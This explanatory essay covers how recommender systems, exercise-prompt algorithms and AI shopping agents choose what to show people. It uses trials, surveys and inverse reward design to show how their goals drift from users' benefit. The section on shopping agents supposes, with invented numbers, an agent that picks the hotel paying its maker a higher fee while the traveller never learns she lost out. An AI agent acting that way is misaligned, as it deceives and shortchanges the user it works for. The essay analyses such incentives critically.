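### Prompts sent at the right moment

A just-in-time prompt is a message that arrives when sensor data suggest the user can act on it, such as one proposing a walk at lunchtime on a dry day. In *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, Qian, Walton and colleagues contrast such prompts with help that users have to look for, which reaches only those who realise they need it. But prompts interrupt people, and too many of them irritate users, who may eventually stop noticing them.

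An ordinary trial, which gives prompts to one group and none to another, can show whether the prompts work overall, but not which ones help at which moments. Klasnja and others proposed the micro-randomised trial in 2015, partly because theories of behaviour are rarely precise enough to determine when a prompt should arrive. In this design, a program randomises each participant again at every moment when it might send a prompt. Researchers then compare what people do after a prompt with what they do at similar moments without one. The program sends nothing when a message would be unsafe, for example while someone is driving.

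The best-known example is HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking. Klasnja, Smith and colleagues (2018) tested it on 44 adults for six weeks in *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*. Participants chose five times of day, and at each one the app randomly sent a suggestion to walk, a suggestion to break up a period of sitting, or nothing. Each person could be randomised up to 210 times, so even a small group provides thousands of comparisons.

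On average, a suggestion added 35 steps to the 253 that people otherwise took in the next half hour. This 14% increase fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Suggestions to walk added 59 steps, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect. At the start of the study, a suggestion to walk added 271 steps, more than doubling the half-hour count, but the effect faded over time.

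A half-hour count also can't show whether someone took an additional walk or just went at two o'clock instead of four.

### Learning when to send nothing

The next version of HeartSteps used a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options and gets feedback only on the one it picked. It therefore has to balance trying options with little data against using those that have worked. A simple bandit would send a prompt whenever it predicted that doing so would increase steps in the next half hour, without accounting for the effect on later prompts.

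*Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) adds a term for this burden, called dosage, which the program updates at every decision:

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has just sent a prompt

With five decisions a day, a prompt's contribution to the dosage takes nearly three days to halve. If the app sends a prompt at every decision, the dosage climbs towards 20.

Suppose a prompt adds 100 steps for a user with a dosage of zero, and 4 fewer steps for each point of dosage (these numbers are invented). The table shows the long-run results if the app sends prompts at a fixed share of the five daily moments, chosen at random.

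| Share of moments with a prompt | Average dosage | Steps added by each prompt | Steps added per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 84 | 84 |
| 50% | 10 | 60 | 150 |
| 62.5% | 12.5 | 50 | 156 |
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 100 |

A bandit that optimizes for only the next half hour ends up in the bottom row, because even there each prompt adds 20 steps. Skipping one prompt would lose those 20 steps but make later prompts more effective, by 4 steps, then 3.8, then 3.61 and so on, for a total of 80. A program that includes these later gains in its calculation sends fewer prompts and gets the user to walk more.

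Planning ahead led some simulated recommenders to change their users' tastes, but here it spares the user some interruptions because the reward is her walking. However, the dosage term counts irritation only if it makes prompts less effective, so there is no penalty for sending messages she resents if she walks anyway. The researchers tested the algorithm in simulations and in a pilot with eight people, too few to show whether it increases walking.

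### Google's trial on Fitbit users

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. Most of the researchers work at Google, which owns Fitbit. In 2024 they randomly assigned 13,463 American Fitbit users to one of four groups for 60 days. All the users had reported walking fewer than 8,000 steps a day. One group got no additional prompts. The other three groups got one extra prompt a day, at either 6 a.m. or 3 p.m., on one of six themes, such as planning or the benefits of exercise.

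For the second group, the program chose the theme and time at random. For the third, it used people's answers to an initial survey about what kept them from exercising and when they wanted messages. For the fourth, a bandit algorithm made the choice, learning from users' characteristics and recent walking. Its reward was the change in a user's steps from her usual level over the 24 hours after a prompt.

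| Group | Steps per day before | Steps per day in month 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional prompts | 5,660 | 5,949 | +289 |
| Random prompts | 5,594 | 5,948 | +353 |
| Prompts based on the survey | 5,615 | 5,969 | +354 |
| Learned prompts | 5,606 | 6,096 | +490 |

All four groups walked more, perhaps because the trial ran from winter into summer or because people who join an exercise study already intend to exercise. Google could truthfully say that users with learned prompts added 490 steps a day, but those users would have added most of the steps anyway. Using a model, the researchers attribute 210 steps a day to the learned prompts, about two minutes of walking.

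The evidence that learning itself helped is weaker. In the first month, users given the bandit's prompts took 218 more steps a day than users given random prompts, a clear difference. By the second month, the estimate had fallen to 147 steps, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison of learned prompts with no prompts showed a significant difference that month, but it was not one of the researchers' four primary comparisons, none of which did.

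Only 57% of the people assigned to a group entered the main analysis. Some withdrew or turned out to be ineligible, and others had too few days with at least 500 steps, which the researchers took as a sign that they weren't wearing the device. The results therefore describe people who kept wearing their trackers.

Asking people about their obstacles did not help either, since prompts based on the survey did no better than random ones. A selector that has users' stated preferences therefore does not necessarily serve them better. The reasons people give for not exercising may be a poor guide to what stops them on a particular day months later. The exit survey is hard to interpret because 78% of respondents in the group with learned prompts would recommend the prompts to friends or family, but so would 49% of respondents in the group that had received none.

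### More use without better health

All three quantities diverged in a trial of people with high blood pressure. In *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues (2026) analysed prompts sent to 287 people over six months. Four times a day, a program randomly chose whether to send a message about activity, a message about eating less salt, or nothing.

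The activity messages had no detectable effect on steps in the next hour. The diet messages nearly doubled use of the app in the next hour, but people did not record more low-salt food choices over the next day. A message selector rewarded for app use would have learned to send more diet messages. The app relied on people's own reports, so some may have eaten better without recording it.

The whole package, which also included goals and feedback in the app, did better than the individual prompts. After six months, its users walked 489 more steps a day than a comparison group that had only a smartwatch and a blood pressure monitor. They also ate less salt, but their blood pressure did not fall any further than the comparison group's. Many participants had only mildly raised blood pressure and already walked a fair amount, so there may have been little room for improvement.

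The diet messages also had less effect on app use as the months passed. Golbus and colleagues point out that people may have tired of the messages, or may have learned which foods to buy and no longer needed the app. Engagement would fall in either case, so the drop alone doesn't distinguish between them.

### Choosing the target

Many trackers have used a target of 10,000 steps a day, which comes from the name of a 1960s Japanese pedometer. In 2022 Amanda Paluch and colleagues pooled 15 long-term studies and found that the risk of death stopped falling at about 8,000 to 10,000 steps a day for adults under 60, and at 6,000 to 8,000 for older people. The studies were observational, and ill people walk less, so the studies can't establish how much the walking itself helps. Still, if a healthy 70-year-old walks 7,500 steps every day and her tracker shows a message that she has missed her goal,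 the message probably gives her an inaccurate picture of her health.

A fixed target can also discourage people who are far from reaching it. *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals* (Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues, 2018) compared a constant target of 10,000 steps with targets that a program adjusted for each person. In the ten-week trial of 64 people, daily steps fell by about 390 with adjusted targets and about 1,350 with the fixed one. Both groups started from an already raised level because they had used the app during the initial period.

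The choice of objective matters here too. If the program were rewarded for each day a user reached their target, it could succeed by setting very low targets.

### Do trackers improve health?

Reviews mostly agree that trackers increase walking. In 2022 Ty Ferguson and colleagues summarised 39 earlier reviews covering about 164,000 people, and estimated that trackers add roughly 1,800 steps a day and reduce weight by about 1 kg. Effects on blood pressure, cholesterol and quality of life were usually small and often undetectable. Trackers may increase walking more than apps alone do. *A Scientific Overview of Smartphone Applications and Electronic Devices for Weight Management* cites trials in which pedometers added nearly 2,500 steps a day, while exercise apps added about 480, a gain that could have been due to chance.

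These gains exceed the 210 steps in Google's trial, but the reviews mostly compare people who have a tracker with people who don't. Everyone in Google's trial already owned one, so the trial measured only what better prompts add. Much of a tracker's benefit may come from seeing the step count, which doesn't require a selector.

The best-known disappointment was in a weight-loss study, the IDEA trial, published in *JAMA* in 2016. It enrolled 471 overweight or obese adults aged 18 to 35. According to NHLBI's *Innovative Approaches for Diet, Exercise, and Activity (IDEA)*, everyone spent six months on the same program of diet, exercise and group sessions. Everyone then got text messages and phone calls. Half recorded their exercise and food on a website, while the other half wore a device that measured their activity and gave feedback.

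After two years, participants without the device had lost 5.9 kg and those with it had lost 3.5 kg, according to *Exercise in Obesity*. Both groups had improved their fitness, activity and diet. People who saw how much energy they had burned may have allowed themselves more food, but the trial did not test this. The comparison group had a good program and also kept records, so the trial does not show that a tracker is worse than nothing. It shows that adding measurement to help that already works can make the result worse. The device dates from around 2010 and did not learn when to prompt people.

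*Long-Term Weight Management Using Wearable Technology in Overweight and Obese Adults* reached a compatible conclusion in three studies of both weight and activity. People with devices improved, but overall no more than the comparison groups did. Eric Finkelstein and colleagues ran another trial with 800 adults in Singapore. After a year, people with trackers had not improved in weight or blood pressure, even if they had earned cash for walking, and only about one in ten still wore the tracker.

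### When measuring spoils the activity

A user who walks for pleasure may enjoy it less if she counts her steps. In 2016 the marketing researcher Jordan Etkin reported six experiments on activities such as walking, reading and colouring. People who could see their output did more but enjoyed it less, because measurement made a pleasant activity feel more like work. They could also become less inclined to continue once the measuring stopped. A recommender system rewarded for this week's steps would detect only the initial increase in activity.

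The effect was weaker when people already thought of the activity as a task. Someone who walks on her doctor's orders may therefore lose little by using a tracker, but someone who loves her evening walk might be better off without one.

Sleep is a harder case than walking, because trying harder to sleep tends to keep people awake. In 2017 Kelly Baron and colleagues described three patients with "orthosomnia", their term for anxiety about a tracker's sleep data that had become strong enough to interfere with treatment. Three cases are too few to show how common it is. The next year, Dimitri Gavriloff and colleagues published a small experiment testing whether the score itself can do harm. They gave people with insomnia invented feedback about the previous night's sleep. Those who got bad news felt less alert and had a worse mood during the day than those who got good news.

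### Streaks, subscriptions and daily wear

A streak counts the days in a row on which a user has reached her goal. It can get her to exercise on a day when she otherwise wouldn't. But muscles need rest, and a user with a fever should not exercise just to save a 200-day streak. Missing one day also resets the streak to zero, though it makes almost no difference to her fitness. Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch found in 2023 that people were less likely to continue an activity after an app showed them a broken streak than after it showed them an intact one. In 2024 Apple began to let owners of its watch pause their daily activity goals without losing their streaks. This keeps the incentive and removes much of the pressure to exercise when ill.

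The maker of a fitness device has its own reasons to want an unbroken record. Whoop sells its bands with a paid membership, and Oura charges a monthly fee for most of the analysis its ring provides, so both, like Netflix, depend on renewals. Some pressure to wear the device is innocent, because it can't count steps when it isn't worn. Participants in the year-long follow-up to HeartSteps were expected to wear a Fitbit for at least ten hours every day, according to its protocol, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*. When researchers later modelled how engagement and walking affect each other, in *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior*, they picked ten participants with fairly complete data, a choice that can easily leave out people who lose interest in the device.

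The maker's and user's interests diverge when the user no longer needs the device. Someone who has walked to work every day for a year may have a settled habit. That is a success for her, but she might then cancel her subscription. If the selector's reward included daily wear, it would have an incentive to make her feel that her walks counted only when the device recorded them.

Makers also have an interest in the data. *Our metrics ourselves* (Crawford et al., 2015) compares wearables with the bathroom scale, whose maker profited from the sale but never learned what anyone weighed. A wearable sends its readings to the company, where data from many users have their own commercial value. The readings can also reach other institutions. By late 2014, a Canadian law firm was using a client's Fitbit data to support a personal injury claim.

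### Coaches built on language models

Until recently, a selector could only pick from messages people had written in advance. In Google's trial, language models drafted some of the roughly 155 messages, and behavioural scientists checked them. Newer products let users talk to a language model. Whoop introduced a coach based on OpenAI's models in 2023, and in October 2025 Google began a public preview for Fitbit subscribers of a coach built on its Gemini models.

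A conversation can provide information that a step count doesn't. If a user's steps halve in a week, a bandit algorithm can detect only that its prompts have stopped working, but a coach can ask why and learn that her knee hurts. She can also change her goal by explaining why the old one no longer suits her.

Whether this makes people healthier is still unclear. In 2025 Matthew Jörke and colleagues at Stanford tested an app called Bloom on 54 people for four weeks, with and without a coach based on a language model. Both groups became more active, and the difference between them was not significant. Those with the coach reported more helpful attitudes to exercise, which might matter later. The trial was too small and short to rule out a useful effect. Golbus and colleagues cite a 2020 trial in which a conversational coaching app did not lower blood pressure significantly more than a simpler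 app with a home monitor, though users of the coaching app felt more confident about controlling their blood pressure.

Confidence and pleasant conversations are good for users, but they also keep people subscribed. A maker that judged its coach by the length of the chats would again be rewarding engagement, even though it can count users' steps.

### Do fitness devices support autonomy?

Owens and Cribb (2017), in *‘My Fitbit Thinks I Can Do Better!’*, partly accept that the objections to nudging disappear when the user has chosen both the device and the goal. If a woman wants to be someone who exercises, a tracker that gets her off the sofa helps her act on the desire she endorses. But Owens and Cribb have two reservations.

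Deciding to be healthier is different from being able to do it. A tracker gives its owner information and encouragement, but it doesn't provide free evenings, safe streets or money for better food. People who already have these things can act on a prompt, while those who don't may get a daily reminder of a failure they can't do much about, and may come to blame themselves for it. Owens and Cribb therefore expect trackers to leave health inequalities as they are or even widen them.

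Owens and Cribb argue that it is fair to ask who can achieve the health goals that makers advertise their devices as a way to reach, even if nobody should expect a wristband to reform society. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't measure who benefits. Google's trial provides slight support for it. Users rated 79% of the messages about their physical surroundings positively, compared with 90% of those about their own ability. Advice about where to walk may be less welcome to people with nowhere good to go, though the messages may also just have been worse.

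The second reservation is that the goal may not remain the user's own. Devices have built-in standards of health, which they reinforce with badges, rankings and commands such as "Time to stand!". In *Fitness Technology and the Templated Body*, Watters writes that her tracker prods her when she departs from its patterns, although she could define good health for herself or with her doctor. Some insurers reward customers for wearing trackers, and a person who exercises for a cheaper policy may be following the insurer's goal more than their own.

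Owens and Cribb's main example is the humorist David Sedaris, who began by adding 3,000 steps to a day of 12,000 and ended up walking 60,000 steps, or more than 25 miles, a day. When his Fitbit broke, he felt free, but then walking seemed pointless without a step count, and he ordered a replacement within five hours. Sedaris writes to amuse, and few people would walk that far for a badge. But his device's records would have shown constant use, every target beaten and no loss of interest.

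## Ways to bring the selector's goal closer to the user's benefit

A selector may not benefit users even when they pick its goal. David Sedaris chose to count his steps, and he still ended up spending much of his day on it. Besides changing the goal, an operator can give the selector better evidence, build in more uncertainty about the goal, limit what the selector does, or let users adjust it. Users can also bring their own selector.

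### Predicting survey answers

The audits of Twitter and X found gaps between what the feeds promoted and what users said they wanted or valued. The obvious remedy is to ask users about a few items and predict their answers about the rest, as YouTube does with its star ratings.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook uses viewer feedback to adapt its short-video recommendations. In randomly chosen viewing sessions, the service asks viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they just saw matches their interests. Engineers convert each rating to a yes or a no. They then train a small model to predict that answer from the main ranking program's existing predictions for that viewer and video, along with facts about both.

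The small model learns which patterns go with a yes. For example, videos with a long predicted watch time but little chance of a "like" might tend to get a no. Since the main program makes its predictions for every candidate video, the small model can estimate the answer for videos that nobody has rated. Its estimate becomes one more term in the ranking score.

Facebook had previously guessed people's interests with simple rules. Viewers agreed with 48.3% of the matches those rules made and 63.2% of the new model's, so more than a third of the new model's matches were still wrong. In a live test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The model also relies heavily on predicted engagement, so it can distinguish a video people value from one they can't resist only if the two differ in its data.

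*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven platforms, five of which already used such surveys. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation in answers. Weak predictions can still change what users see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether it predicted users would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

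The wording of the question strongly affects the answers. Workshop participants found that people give nearly everything a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is too low a bar to separate good posts from excellent ones. People also answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world. An operator can exploit this by trying wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a decision it already wanted to make.

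Asking about people's lives instead of single posts would come closer to measuring benefit, but changes in ranking barely affect the answers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, even large changes typically shift measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its feed and found no difference in well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone without it for six months. An operator can't tune a feed week by week with a measure that moves so little. Narrower questions work better. For instance, one platform could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found it hard to improve anyone's general well-being.

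### Asking whether users will come back

In *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues used a newer survey question. They asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen, and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. They asked separate samples whether a video was worth their time (76,263 answers) or matched their interests (58,872).

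The researchers then predicted whether each person would come back to watch videos the next day. They started with a model that used only behaviour and background facts, and added the answer to one question at a time.

| Information in the model | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| With "likely to return" | 83.0% | 76.0% |
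| With "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| With "matches my interests" | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a clear difference. To use it in a feed, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability that a given user would answer it positively for a given video. Videos with a probability above 0.76 get a fixed bonus in the ranking, and those below 0.38 get a penalty proportional to how far below 0.38 they fall. Videos in between get no adjustment because the estimate is too uncertain to act on.

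In a 14-day live test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reports of bad content fell by 1.36%, and use of the "not interested" button fell by 2.6%. Users seem to have disliked less of what they saw, which is a modest improvement.

But the question is whether people will return to the platform, which is also what the company wants. Someone who opens the app every night and regrets it the next morning can truthfully answer "very likely", while someone who has just learned from a video how to contest a parking fine may answer "unlikely" because she has no further use for such videos. A selector trained on these answers would rank the videos that keep the first person coming back above the one that helped the second.

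Of the three questions in the table, "worth your time" comes closest to measuring benefit to the user, but it didn't improve the prediction of next-day returns. An operator that chooses survey questions by how well they predict retention would discard it. The two questions overlap, since people's average answers to them correlated at 0.63 within types of content, so a feed trained on one will partly serve what the other measures. Bakhshi and colleagues accept that a two-week test can't establish long-term value to users.

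### Letting users set the values in a feed

Surveys leave the operator in charge of the question. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a tool that lets users say directly what their X feed should contain. It uses the 19 basic values from Schwartz's theory, such as caring, tradition and wealth. A language model scores how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user moves a slider for each value between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more), and the tool ranks posts by

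score = sum of (slider setting × strength of the value in the post)

Suppose a user weights caring at 1, tradition at −0.5 and wealth at −0.25. A post about a family reunion that scores 5 for caring and 3 for tradition gets a total of 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. A post about a lottery win that scores 6 for wealth gets −1.5 and moves down.

In 2025, the researchers tested whether people could tell a feed ranked by their values from X's own. In the first experiment, 141 American users saw two versions of their feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value they had rated highly in a questionnaire. They picked out the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second experiment, 250 users set the sliders themselves, with a limit on how many they could move. More control made the feed harder to recognise. Users who moved one slider recognised theirs 72.6%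 of the time, while those who moved more than one still did so 61.5% of the time.

A user can recognise a feed without being better off with it. Each participant used the tool in a single session, so nobody knows whether they would have kept their settings for a month or been glad of them. The tool also only reordered posts that X had already selected, largely for engagement, so it could not promote a value that hardly appeared among them.

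Users who get what they ask for may also see little outside their existing tastes. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from people's answers, posts from the other political side became rarer, and a slider lets users reduce posts that express any value they dislike. The tool's designers suggest limiting how far one person can move a value from what is typical in the population, or seeking out posts that express other values but still appeal widely. Either remedy would reduce the control that the sliders give users. The designers also acknowledge that a platform or a government could use the same method to impose its values on everybody.

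### A selector that doubts its goal

All these methods give the selector a better goal, but it still pursues that goal literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a program should instead treat the goal it receives as evidence of what its designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her instructions give no useful guidance about it, and a robot that follows them literally may drive into it. But Alice expected the robot to work where there was no lava, so she would have written the same instructions whether or not she minded losing it in lava. A robot that accounts for this can infer that her instructions don't show whether she wants it to avoid lava.

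The method assumes that designers tend to choose goals that work well in the setting they are designing for:

P(stated goal | true goal) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is how good the resulting behaviour would be in that setting, judged by the true goal, β is the designer's assumed competence, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The program uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true goal from the stated goal. It then picks the action whose worst outcome across the plausible goals is the least bad.

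An invented example applies this to video. An operator rewards minutes watched, after testing the service on people watching in the afternoon. It may have meant that viewing is always good, or that viewing is good unless the user had planned to be asleep. Both goals fit the afternoon tests equally well. At one in the morning, they come apart:

| Action | Value if viewing is always good | Value if sleep matters | Average |
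|---|---|---|---|
| Start the next episode | 6 | −5 | 0.5 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program that follows its goal literally starts the episode, and so does one that averages over the two goals. A cautious program stops because a loss of 5 is possible.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot rather than a feed. The robot reliably avoided lava in simple versions of the task, but did worse when it had to rely on a program that classified the terrain. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and a cautious feed might never suggest an evening class that the user would have loved. The method also assumes that the designer's errors follow a simple pattern and doesn't allow for systematic bias, whereas Lerman argues that clicks are consistently biased towards quick reactions.

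Another difficulty is that the program recovers the designer's goal, which may not be the user's. *Active Inverse Reward Design (2018)*, a follow-up paper, describes the true goal as something the designer knows implicitly. A feed's designer works for its operator, who may really want advertising revenue. To serve the user, the program would have to interpret her requests in the same way, treating "more science videos" as a clue to what she wants instead of an order.

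Burr and colleagues consider the idea worth exploring, but they point out that people decide in more than one way. At one in the morning, for example, a user may feel an impulse to watch the next episode but, on reflection, want to sleep. The program may infer both wishes with near certainty and still have no basis for choosing between them.

Avoiding the worst outcome doesn't settle the matter either, because the result depends on which option counts as zero. The table treats stopping as zero. If the program instead treats watching as zero, stopping scores −6 if viewing is always good and +5 if sleep matters, so the cautious choice is to keep playing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note this sensitivity in their appendix and tried several starting points. For a feed, choosing a starting point means deciding which of the user's two selves to favor when the program is unsure. Hadfield-Menell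 and colleagues expect that programs will need to ask follow-up questions, but a user may answer differently at one in the morning than at breakfast.

### Breaks, caps and variety

An operator can also keep the selector's goal unchanged and limit how the selector pursues it. Burr and colleagues suggest adding negative feedback to counter the loops in which a selector and a user reinforce each other. A feed could occasionally include opinions the user does not normally see, or limit consumption by people at risk of addiction.

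They also raise objections to their own suggestion. Variety may conflict with users' autonomy, as critics say prompts to reflect do. Some users, such as members of a minority who value a place to talk without facing criticism, may not want variety. It may also not work, since some studies found that corrections strengthened people's existing political beliefs, though others dispute how often this happens. And a company whose revenue depends on engagement has little reason to make its selector less effective.

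The autonomy objection is much weaker when users set the limits themselves, as participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment did. Breaks and caps that the service imposes are harder to defend because they also interrupt people who are using it by choice.

An operator can avoid some of those interruptions by intervening only for the users at greatest risk. Cunningham and colleagues mention work on a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, rather than for the average user. This avoids interrupting most people, but the service has to infer from behaviour alone who is vulnerable, and then treat those users differently without their asking.

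Adding variety is also risky, since content from the opposing party can raise polarisation as well as lower it. A gentler method, bridging-based ranking, promotes posts that appeal to people who normally disagree, without forcing anyone to read attacks on their own side. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that only one side engaged with. But a post about a problem that affects only a small group may never win broad approval, however important it is to them.

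The revenue objection depends partly on how long the company is willing to wait. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and passed that of the comparison group. Facebook removed many of its quality measures for a random group of users, who saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active than other users after two years. Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Results from such a test would have counted against YouTube's change and in favour of removing Facebook's quality measures. However, both cases concern bad content, and a limit on late-night use might never recover the revenue it loses.

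### What users do with controls

Services now offer more ways to adjust a feed than they did a few years ago. Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update added a "Not Interested" button to Facebook's short videos. A year later, Facebook began to accept typed requests. Bluesky, a rival to X, goes further by letting users subscribe to feeds that run on different algorithms, and outside tools such as Graze help them write their own. On Mastodon, users can choose among servers with different rules for what appears.

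Controls are weak because few people use them. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop reported that at most a few per cent of users used any control other than following accounts. Jonathan Stray, who co-wrote the workshop paper, put the figure at 1% or 2% in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*. Stray expected that people would soon be able to tell TikTok in words to show fewer videos about trains. Other participants doubted that users who rarely press a button would write whole sentences. The workshop's figures predate Facebook's typed requests, so they can't show whether people will write them.

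Low use doesn't mean that everyone is content with the default. An internal Meta document from 2021 describes a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. When the setting was off by default, 0.72% of users turned it on, but 35% left it on when it was on by default. Many people apparently accept either default, so the company that chooses it has most of the power.

However, a control can help people who never use it if the selector learns from those who do. Facebook trained a model to predict dislikes from signals such as clicks on the small "X" in the corner of a post. Using the model in ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and cut inflammatory viral content by 8% to 10%. The "X" works better than most controls because it is on every post and takes a second to use.

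People also try to manipulate anything that affects others' feeds. Some users report posts they merely disagree with in order to bury them, so platforms cap the influence of such signals.

Other users try to retrain the selector through ordinary engagement. Shirali's music listener turns down a singer she likes to get calmer recommendations for herself. Some users try to change what other people see. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, and 32 had deliberately engaged with something, or avoided it, for this reason. The sample is small and came from a paid survey site, but the practice clearly extends beyond a few activists.

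In one model, mainstream readers can help a recommender serve people with niche tastes by engaging with niche books. A recommender that predicts one person's taste from other people's has limited data, so it learns the strongest patterns first. If most users like popular books and a small group likes niche ones, the program may never learn the small group's taste and will offer its members bestsellers. If enough mainstream readers engage with a niche book, the pattern becomes strong enough for the program to learn, and it starts recommending the book to the people who wanted it. But if mainstream readers engage with niche books too much, the program will classify them as niche readers too.

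Fedorova and colleagues simulated such a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site for book lovers. Recommendations for the niche readers improved significantly, while overall accuracy barely changed. In the model, a platform that wants engagement also gains, because the campaigners click more than they otherwise would. The company may therefore profit from a protest against its own algorithm and have little reason to fix the problem. The finding also complicates the argument that clicks reveal preferences, since these users click on things so that someone else will see them.

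### Personal agents that browse and buy

A user can also have her own selector. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse and OpenAI launched dots, two AI agents that can search, compare products and complete purchases for their users. Unlike a feed, an agent usually starts from a stated need. When shopping, a dot may weigh price, availability and reviews against the user's budget, according to Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant*, although OpenAI did not disclose how much weight each gets. Dots also make unprompted suggestions. One learned the tastes of an OpenAI employee's family and now proposes an outing every Sunday.

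An agent that serves its user could counter much of the influence of a shop's own selector. It can keep checking results past the first few, and countdown timers need not affect its choices. In Inside Retail's *Who makes the cut when Meta’s Muse AI goes shopping?*, the chief executive of an AI company describes an assistant that booked her a hair appointment and declined a $76.50 extra. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent from its site in September. One of its concerns was that people could buy through the agent without seeing any advertisements, though that may benefit the buyers.

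Whether the agent serves its user depends partly on how its maker earns money. Muse has no advertisements, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects that "over time we will profit by taking a small fee from transactions" (IBTimes Australia, *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses*). Merchants would reportedly pay the fee.

An invented example shows how fees could change an agent's choice. Hotel A would leave a traveller £60 better off than staying at home and would pay the agent's maker £4. Hotel B would leave her £50 better off and pay £16. An agent that counts only the traveller's benefit picks A. One that gives fees equal weight scores A at 64 and B at 66, so it picks B. She enjoys her stay and approves of the agent because she never learns that A would have left her £10 better off.

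Even if an agent's maker charged every merchant the same percentage, it would still earn more from an expensive hotel than a cheap one, and nothing if the agent advised the user to stay at home. Meta is also considering a fee when Muse saves people money, which fits users' interests better, though someone must then decide what they would have paid without it. There is no public evidence that Muse or dots favour purchases that pay their makers more, but the incentive is a reason to check.

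Advertising can influence an agent even if the agent shows no advertisements. *Meta Muse wickelt 51 Prozent der Agenten-Bestellungen ab* (etailment, 2026), a German article based on CNBC's reporting, describes how Instagram sends users to Muse with posts they have saved, which often contain products or advertisements. Muse then helps them find the product again and buy it. One in four Muse users shops with it, and a senior manager told CNBC that Muse makes Instagram's advertisements more effective. This may be just what users want, since they chose to save the posts, but they saved them from a feed that another selector had ranked, so that selector also influences what they buy.

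According to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*, Meta doesn't pass conversations with Muse to its advertising systems, though shopping may "indirectly" affect the ads people see. OpenAI says it doesn't use information from dots to target ads, but it has not ruled out placing ads in them. An analyst quoted by Digiday thinks companies should have to disclose the incentives behind any ad shown to an agent.

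### One option instead of a list

An agent that returns a single recommendation saves the user time, and a long list is not neutral either, since a shop has usually arranged it and sold some of the top places. But a list lets the user see what she is giving up. Looking through ten hotels, she may discover that a room with a view costs £10 more, or that she would prefer a different town. If people partly construct their preferences while comparing options, an agent that does all the comparing also shapes what they want.

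A shopper who lets an agent choose for her loses a way to catch mistakes. Inside Retail gives the example of two shops that sell the same trainers. One is cheaper, but only with a discount code from a banner that the agent can't read, so the agent recommends the more expensive shop. A shopper who saw both shops might have noticed the banner.

The agent also learns less from approval of a single suggestion than from a choice among several. Joachims and colleagues found that clicks are fairly good evidence when read as a preference for one result over another the person had looked at. Approval of a single suggestion involves no such comparison, so it shows only that the suggestion was good enough to accept. A maker that counts approvals as successes would be repeating the mistake of treating a click as proof of benefit.

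Both agents currently ask the user before they spend money, in most cases. OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits and approve some kinds of purchase in advance, according to Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up*. Advance approval suits someone who reorders the same coffee every month, but for a hotel or a sofa it would remove the user's last chance to compare options.

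As a compromise, the agent could show its choice with two or three alternatives, its reason for ranking that choice first, and what its maker would earn from each. Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing* describes a hypothetical version in which companies can pay to appear among the alternatives but never to be the main answer. The user could ignore the sponsored alternatives but would still have to trust that money hadn't influenced the main answer. Outsiders could test for that influence by giving the agent the same request many times, varying only the fee, and checking whether its answer changes.
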